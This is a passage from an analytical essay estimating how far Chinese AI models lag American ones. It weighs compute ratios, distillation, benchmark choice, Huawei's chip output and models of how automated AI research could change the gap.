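| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 | 7.5 to 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 8.5 |

The lag widened in 2025 by much more than the formula predicts. It narrowed again in 2026, although the American lead in compute kept growing. Raschka's figures suggest that the narrowing continued into the autumn, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released for download and K3.1 Pro was only 64. The narrowing doesn't depend on Moonshot alone, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came within a point of Kimi K3 on Epoch's index in August.

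The formula predicts a capability lag of months, which is roughly right, while the compute lag alone would suggest almost two years. Its prediction was accurate for December 2025 but three to four months too long for July 2026, and it got the direction of this year's change in the lag wrong.

The data are too noisy for a stricter test. The release of Kimi K3 cut the lag of China's best model from about 7.1 months to 4.4 in one day. The scores are also uncertain, and the 90% range for Kimi K3 is 5 points wide. Under the formula, doubling China's stock equals 2.8 months of progress, or about 3 points on the index, so even a very large delivery of chips might be hard to detect in test results.

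### Why the gap narrowed in 2026

American companies may have held back their best models. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 thinks that companies delayed releases because of legal uncertainty about models with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities, and that more thorough safety testing could account for another month.

But Mythos can't explain much of the narrowing. It scored well above Kimi K3, but GPT-5.4 Pro had publicly passed Kimi K3's level by 5 March, so counting Mythos from February would lengthen Kimi K3's lag by only nine days. Unreleased models matter more for the forward lag, because they raise the level that China has to reach. They may also matter more for the autumn figures. scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had finished training Fable 5.1 well before it came out in September, and K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag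 is counted from that release. For delayed releases to explain the whole change since December 2025, American companies would have to be holding models back about three months longer than before, relative to Chinese companies.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. The timing is consistent with distillation, as scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on a popular index since sometime between August and October 2025. But followers may improve faster because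 the leaders have shown them what works, and these sources don't measure how much distillation contributes.

Shared algorithms alone can't explain a lag of five months, because the formula already assumes that China gets every improvement immediately, and it still gives a lag of 8.5 months at a compute ratio of about 8. To be only five months behind, Chinese developers would have to perform as if the ratio were about 3.3, or as if they had two and a half times as much compute as they do. Distillation could close this gap by sparing them experiments and training that American companies had to pay for.

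Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading laboratories would also produce a five-month lag, without any copying. The ratio explains the size of the lag better than the change in it, unless China's leading laboratories gained a larger share of the country's chips during 2026. Nobody has published good figures on that share.

The size of the gap depends on the benchmark. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, less than a third of the lag on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

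Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. After the change, the best open-weight model trailed by 12 points instead of 3, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, co-founder of the research company Trillium Labs, as saying that the old index overrated open-weight models.

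Private questions may not account for the whole difference, because Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests at the same time and added harder coding and science tasks. Chinese models can also do well on private tests. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model came second on a completely private test of office work, close behind Fable 5. But Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, an American model it beat. A developer with few chips can run a model this way for a test but not for millions of users, so high scores don't rule out a shortage of compute.

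Benchmark choice can explain the narrowing on Epoch's index only if the index's bias towards Chinese models grew during 2026. That is possible, but the evidence from Artificial Analysis concerns a different index. Distillation and benchmark choice together seem the most likely explanation for the change, with held-back American models adding somewhat to the apparent narrowing in the autumn. No one has separated these effects, so this judgement is based on timing and circumstance.

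The last possible explanation is the delay between installing new chips and releasing a model, because developers need months to run experiments and train. A model released in July 2026 may reflect the compute each country had a year earlier, when the ratio was about 7 instead of 8. Using the earlier ratio lowers the predicted lag by less than a month, so delay explains little of the narrowing so far.

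Because new compute takes time to show up in models, the growth of the American lead in 2026 may not be visible in them yet, and the next year offers a better test. On the central projections, the compute ratio reaches nearly 14 at the end of 2027, and slower American growth makes each step in the ratio worth more months. The formula then gives a capability lag of about 12 months. If the best Chinese models are still only three to five months behind at that point, or a few months after it to allow for the delay, national compute will have proved a poor guide to the capability gap. Estimates of how many months an infusion of chips saves should then be given little weight.

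## When a temporary jump could change later growth

The projections so far assume that a one-time infusion adds to China's stock of chips but doesn't change how many chips Huawei makes or how fast Chinese researchers find better algorithms. If either assumption is wrong, the infusion could have effects that outlast the chips. Imports could slow Huawei's growth or help pay for it. More chips would also speed up Chinese research, but American laboratories benefit from the same effect and have about nine times as much compute.

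### Whether imports take sales from Huawei

The Trump administration has argued that Nvidia's sales would slow Huawei by leaving it less revenue to invest in new chips and factories, and by keeping Chinese programmers writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, instead of CANN, Huawei's equivalent. At $25,000 each, the 4.4 million H200s in the doubling case would cost $110 billion, more than nine times the AI chip revenue that Huawei expected for 2026.

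But Huawei didn't need more customers in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's $12 billion forecast for chip revenue was based on orders it already had, including from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Demand for its main chip, the 950PR, exceeded the 750,000 it planned to make, and the price rose about 20%. Because other buyers were waiting, losing one to imports would not have led Huawei to make fewer chips, though it might have had to charge less. If imports had wiped out the whole price increase, Huawei would have lost at most about $2 billion of revenue, and extra money would not have bought it much more memory that year.

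The last two years also suggest that Huawei was limited more by supply than by demand. According to Bernstein, an investment research firm, Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, yet Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025. Nvidia's legal sales then fell almost to nothing, and Huawei's output of computing power grew only about 1.5-fold in 2026. If competition from Nvidia had been the main limit, Huawei's output should have grown more once those sales collapsed. Two years is a short record, though, and Huawei was using up its stock of foreign memory chips at the same time.

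Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei. In spring 2026 it was telling Chinese companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, while US rules allowed them to use H200s only inside China. Together, these restrictions left the H200 with almost no permitted use. Bernstein expected Nvidia's market share in China to fall to roughly 8% in the coming years, partly because officials want Chinese suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. Beijing can therefore admit foreign chips during a shortage and block them once Huawei has chips to spare.

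AI Frontiers suggests competing with Huawei at less risk by selling only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. American companies would then stay in the Chinese market, but Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit from each advance in American chip design. Such sales could take customers from Huawei only when the company had unsold chips, which is unlikely until Chinese memory production grows a great deal.

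On the central path, Chinese factories make about 15 million H100e from 2027 to 2030, and smuggled chips make up the rest of China's additions. An infusion of 4.4 million H100e would leave China no better off at the end of 2030 if it cut that production by 30%. If it instead delayed Chinese production from 2028 onwards by eight months, China would lose about as much compute by the end of 2030 as it had gained from the infusion, and would keep losing compute afterwards. The order books show no sign of an effect that large, but a delay of less than a year would be enough for the administration's argument to work.

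### Huawei's software and DeepSeek

The argument about software is stronger, because software improves through use. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's advantage to a feedback loop with the leading AI companies. These companies run into problems when they push the hardware to its limits, and Nvidia fixes those problems in its software and in the design of its next chip. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. They have a strong reason to get the most out of each chip because they have few of them, and they may share more details of their models with Huawei than secretive American laboratories would with a supplier.

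DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Ascend chips and Huawei's CANN software. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked on the model with DeepSeek before the launch, and DeepSeek gave Huawei early access that it didn't give to Nvidia or AMD. Legal supplies of Nvidia chips had largely ended between the R2 attempt and V4's release, so the timing supports the view that scarcity pushes developers towards Huawei.

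V4 doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for every purpose. In a leaked talk to investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's paying users and do much of its post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run. Much of post-training consists of running a finished model many times, which suits Huawei's Ascend chips. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for V4's main training run.

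Meituan, a food-delivery company, provides better evidence on training. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only about 48 billion for each piece of text. Cunningham estimates that training took about 10^25 operations, which would take 33 days on chips like Huawei's older 910B, and finds Meituan's account technically plausible. LongCat is competent but well below the best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

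Cunningham's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much training capacity better software could add. An Nvidia GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of an Ascend 950DT, but in his model it does eight to ten times as much training. Relative to the Nvidia chip, the Ascend therefore delivers only 50 to 63% of what its specifications suggest. If CANN and Huawei's networking caught up completely, the 15 million H100e that Chinese factories make by 2030 would do as much extra training as 5 to 7 million more H100e do now, a larger gain than the doubling infusion provides.

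If an influx of Nvidia chips stopped this improvement altogether, China would be worse off for training by 2030, but the influx probably wouldn't come close to stopping it. Chinese companies would still buy every Ascend that Huawei could make, and their programmers would still have to get the chips to work. Huawei would mainly lose the best laboratories' help with the hardest jobs, and it only partly has that help now. If the influx reduced the improvement by a fifth, the loss would offset a quarter to a third of the doubling infusion.

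### Imports that tide Chinese laboratories over

Some analysts think imports could speed up China's later growth. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) notes that buyers of American chips are free to use them to build models that compete with American ones. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. More chips would let Chinese companies train better models and serve more customers. They could spend the revenue on Chinese chips once those become available.

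The article contrasts this with Huawei's 5G networks, which advocates of exports often have in mind. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use its software, so one sale leads to others. AI chips can run any developer's models, so Nvidia could win back the Chinese market while American model developers lose customers to Chinese rivals that use Nvidia's chips.

Chinese technology companies are already paying for both foreign and domestic chips. ByteDance, one of the few companies to receive Nvidia's H200s, has also signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Investors are also funding companies that build good models. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation after releasing Kimi K3.

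Extra money would do little for chip production in the next two years, because CXMT hasn't yet learned to make the memory Huawei needs. It could do more from about 2029, when production depends increasingly on how many factories China has built. But by then Beijing's subsidies and CXMT's own large profits will probably matter more than what a few laboratories earned from one batch of H200s, so the effect is likely to be small.

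An infusion in 2027 would probably change Chinese chip production by a few percent, but it's unclear whether production would rise or fall. Lost software effort would slow Huawei slightly, while richer customers would help it. It is therefore reasonable to hold China's later flow of chips fixed for a single delivery during a shortage, but not for large sales that continue after Huawei has chips left over.

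### How a head start in algorithms fades

More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, so an infusion could improve China's algorithms as well as its hardware. Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one, in which A is the efficiency of a country's algorithms and C is its compute:

growth rate of A = k × C^p × A^(−b)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent p measures how much extra compute speeds up research. If p were 1, doubling compute would double the speed, but with p at 0.5 it raises the speed only about 1.4-fold. This exponent is below 1 partly because parallel teams often duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.5, a country whose algorithms are four times as efficient as another's improves them half as fast with the same compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence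 Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that a developer can make only once.

Because of b, a head start in algorithms fades. Suppose two countries have equal compute and one has better algorithms. The leading country has already made the easier discoveries, so its algorithms improve more slowly in percentage terms. If compute is growing, the country behind works through the same discoveries with more chips than its rival had at that stage, so the gap measured in months also shrinks.

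The growth rates used earlier are 3.3-fold a year for compute and sixfold for algorithms. If growth in compute accounts for all of the improvement in algorithms, p must be 1.5 times b, so b is one third when p is 0.5. The table uses these values to show how many months an infusion that doubles China's compute takes off the capability lag. It assumes that China finds all its algorithms itself and that people do the research. The totals use unrounded figures.

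| Time since the infusion | Months saved by the extra chips | Months saved by better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Faster research roughly doubles the benefit left from the infusion after a year. At these growth rates, an advantage in algorithms halves in about 14 months, while the added chips' share of the total stock halves in 7. Still, less than a third of the original saving is left after three years.

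These savings are upper estimates. China's measured lag is too short for it to have found all its algorithms itself, so it must have copied some, and an influx of chips can't speed up the discoveries China copies.

### When AI does the research

The calculation changes if AI systems do the research, because better algorithms then provide more researchers. With twice the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of them depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, so C × A replaces C:

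growth rate of A = k × (C × A)^p × A^(−b) = k × C^p × A^(p − b)

If p is smaller than b, improvements still get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, so progress slows unless compute keeps growing. If p is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A country with better algorithms then improves them faster than a rival with equal compute, and its proportional lead grows.

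However, the lag in months doesn't widen if both countries have the same, unchanging amount of compute. Because the growth rate depends only on A and C, the trailing country improves as fast at each level of efficiency as the leader did at that level, so it repeats the leader's history after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and efficiency doubles every year, the leader's algorithms are about 1.4 times as efficient as the trailing country's. If growth speeds up until efficiency doubles every three months, they are four times as efficient, but the delay is still six months.

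A delay of the same length could matter far more when AI progress is accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if p ÷ b stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows it. At that pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's speed.

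AI labs have not fully automated their research, but they are moving quickly towards full automation. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading developers now employ thousands.

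### What the estimates of p and b imply

Researchers can estimate the ratio of p to b by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort grew, which is easier than estimating either number alone. Tadepalli lists estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues beside his own. The table's last column shows how the growth rate of A changes each time efficiency doubles, once AI does all the research, with p set to 0.5 and compute fixed.

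| Estimate | p ÷ b | Range | Change in the growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | +18% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | +7% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | +6% |
| Tadepalli, mostly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | +2% |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | −7% |

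Most of the central estimates are above 1, which would make progress accelerate, but only one range lies entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the evidence and called it inconclusive, and the newer estimates haven't settled the matter. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate of 3.1 for b from 1930 to 2015, with p set to 1, which gives a ratio of only about 0.3. Software research would have to be unusually productive for the feedback to accelerate progress.

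Tadepalli argues that a high ratio isn't enough, because AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep them from holding up everything else. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs together.

His second condition matters for a chip sale because extra chips don't help with tasks that a country's models aren't good enough to do. Under his central assumption about how well research tasks can substitute for one another, a laboratory whose AI can do half of its research tasks could raise its research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do only 26%, the limit is about 2.2-fold. Anthropic's 26% may not measure quite the same thing, but it suggests that human work still limits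 how much extra chips can speed up research. A country with weaker models would reach this limit sooner.

The computing needed for experiments could be another obstacle. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research as a combination of thinking and computing. If thinking can easily replace computing, a growing number of automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, millions of them will end up waiting for chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't set off an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

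*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute rather than research labour limits algorithmic progress, which rules out this kind of feedback. If that is right, the influx would still speed up Chinese research while the added chips made up a large share of China's stock, but the head start would fade, as it does when people do the research.

### Who gains from faster research

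Parrack roughly estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. That implies a p of about 0.5, because 3.5 to the power 0.51 is 1.9. By the same rule, the ninefold national advantage would make American research three times as fast as Chinese research. An infusion that doubled China's compute would speed up Chinese research about 1.4-fold, but American research would still be more than twice as fast as China's.

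If China depended on its own research, its lag would therefore keep growing after such an infusion. Suppose its algorithms are now five months behind. The United States had about 27 million H100e when its algorithms were where China's are now, and China has 4.4 million. With p at 0.5, China would progress only about 40% as fast as the United States did then, and its lag would grow by 0.6 months every month. Doubling China's compute would reduce that to just over 0.4 months. To hold the lag at five months, China would need about 27 million H100e now and would then have to add compute as fast as the United States did. This is true whether people or AI systems do the research.

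Algorithms that help both sides equally leave the compute ratio unchanged, as Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, but others favour the side with more compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. He thinks this effect only slightly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. But it makes copied algorithms less valuable to a country that lacks the compute for the largest runs.

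Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If advanced AI lets countries turn output into more AI workers, which produce more output, growth could keep accelerating and the largest economy would grow fastest. Under the essay's equation, if one country starts nine times as large as its rival, the rival grows only 11% in the time the larger country takes to grow tenfold, which leaves the larger country 81 times as large. A one-time gift would help the smaller country grow faster, but it would still fall further behind unless the gift made it the larger of the two.

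That example leaves out trade and copying. Forethought thinks a country, or a group of countries trading with each other, would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It considers copying the most serious objection, because a follower can adopt technologies without discovering them itself. It cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

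Copying is the main reason China hasn't fallen behind as fast as its compute alone would imply. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help Chinese developers get from American models. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could act against it.

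Automation might cut off some of these channels. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets. But companies would still sell access to their models, and rivals could train on the answers. If the leading laboratories also kept their best models to themselves, a head start, which the United States would have, could last much longer.

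### When an infusion would last

The doubling would be permanent only if China's yearly additions of chips doubled too, to nearly 19 million H100e in 2030 on the central path. Revenue from one batch of H200s can't double chip production while memory is scarce.

Timing matters more in research. If AI already does nearly all the research and p exceeds b, progress could become so fast that the United States has little time to offset the infusion by building more. Suppose both countries start with the same algorithms, neither copies the other, and their compute stays fixed, with the United States having nine times as much as China. If the United States needs 18 months to reach some level of efficiency, China needs 54. An infusion that doubles China's compute cuts this to 38 months, saving 16. That is far more than the two or three months it takes off the lag at ordinary rates of progress, but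 China still gets there 20 months after the United States.

Faster progress also makes the remaining benefit of an infusion more valuable, even if compute keeps growing. In the earlier example with 3.3-fold growth, a year after a doubling of China's compute, its algorithms are about 2.1 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. At present, that lead shortens the capability lag by only 1.2 months, because growth in compute supplies about 40% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms came to supply nearly all of it, the reduction would approach the full 2.1 months. It would still shrink to about 1.8 months after two years and 1.2 after three, but each month would represent more progress.

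A one-time infusion would give China a lasting lead only if it put China ahead in algorithms and China then had enough compute to stay ahead. Equal compute alone would preserve the existing lag, and even in the parity case China has equal compute for just one day.

A one-time influx of chips would be much more likely to have lasting effects if American research slowed. If only American developers adopted the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, their advantage in research compute would fall to about 2 to 1, and an influx that doubled China's stock of chips would remove nearly all of that advantage. China could then keep from falling further behind through its own research and shorten its lag by copying. This could continue as long as the cap lasted and American companies didn't build fast enough to restore their advantage.
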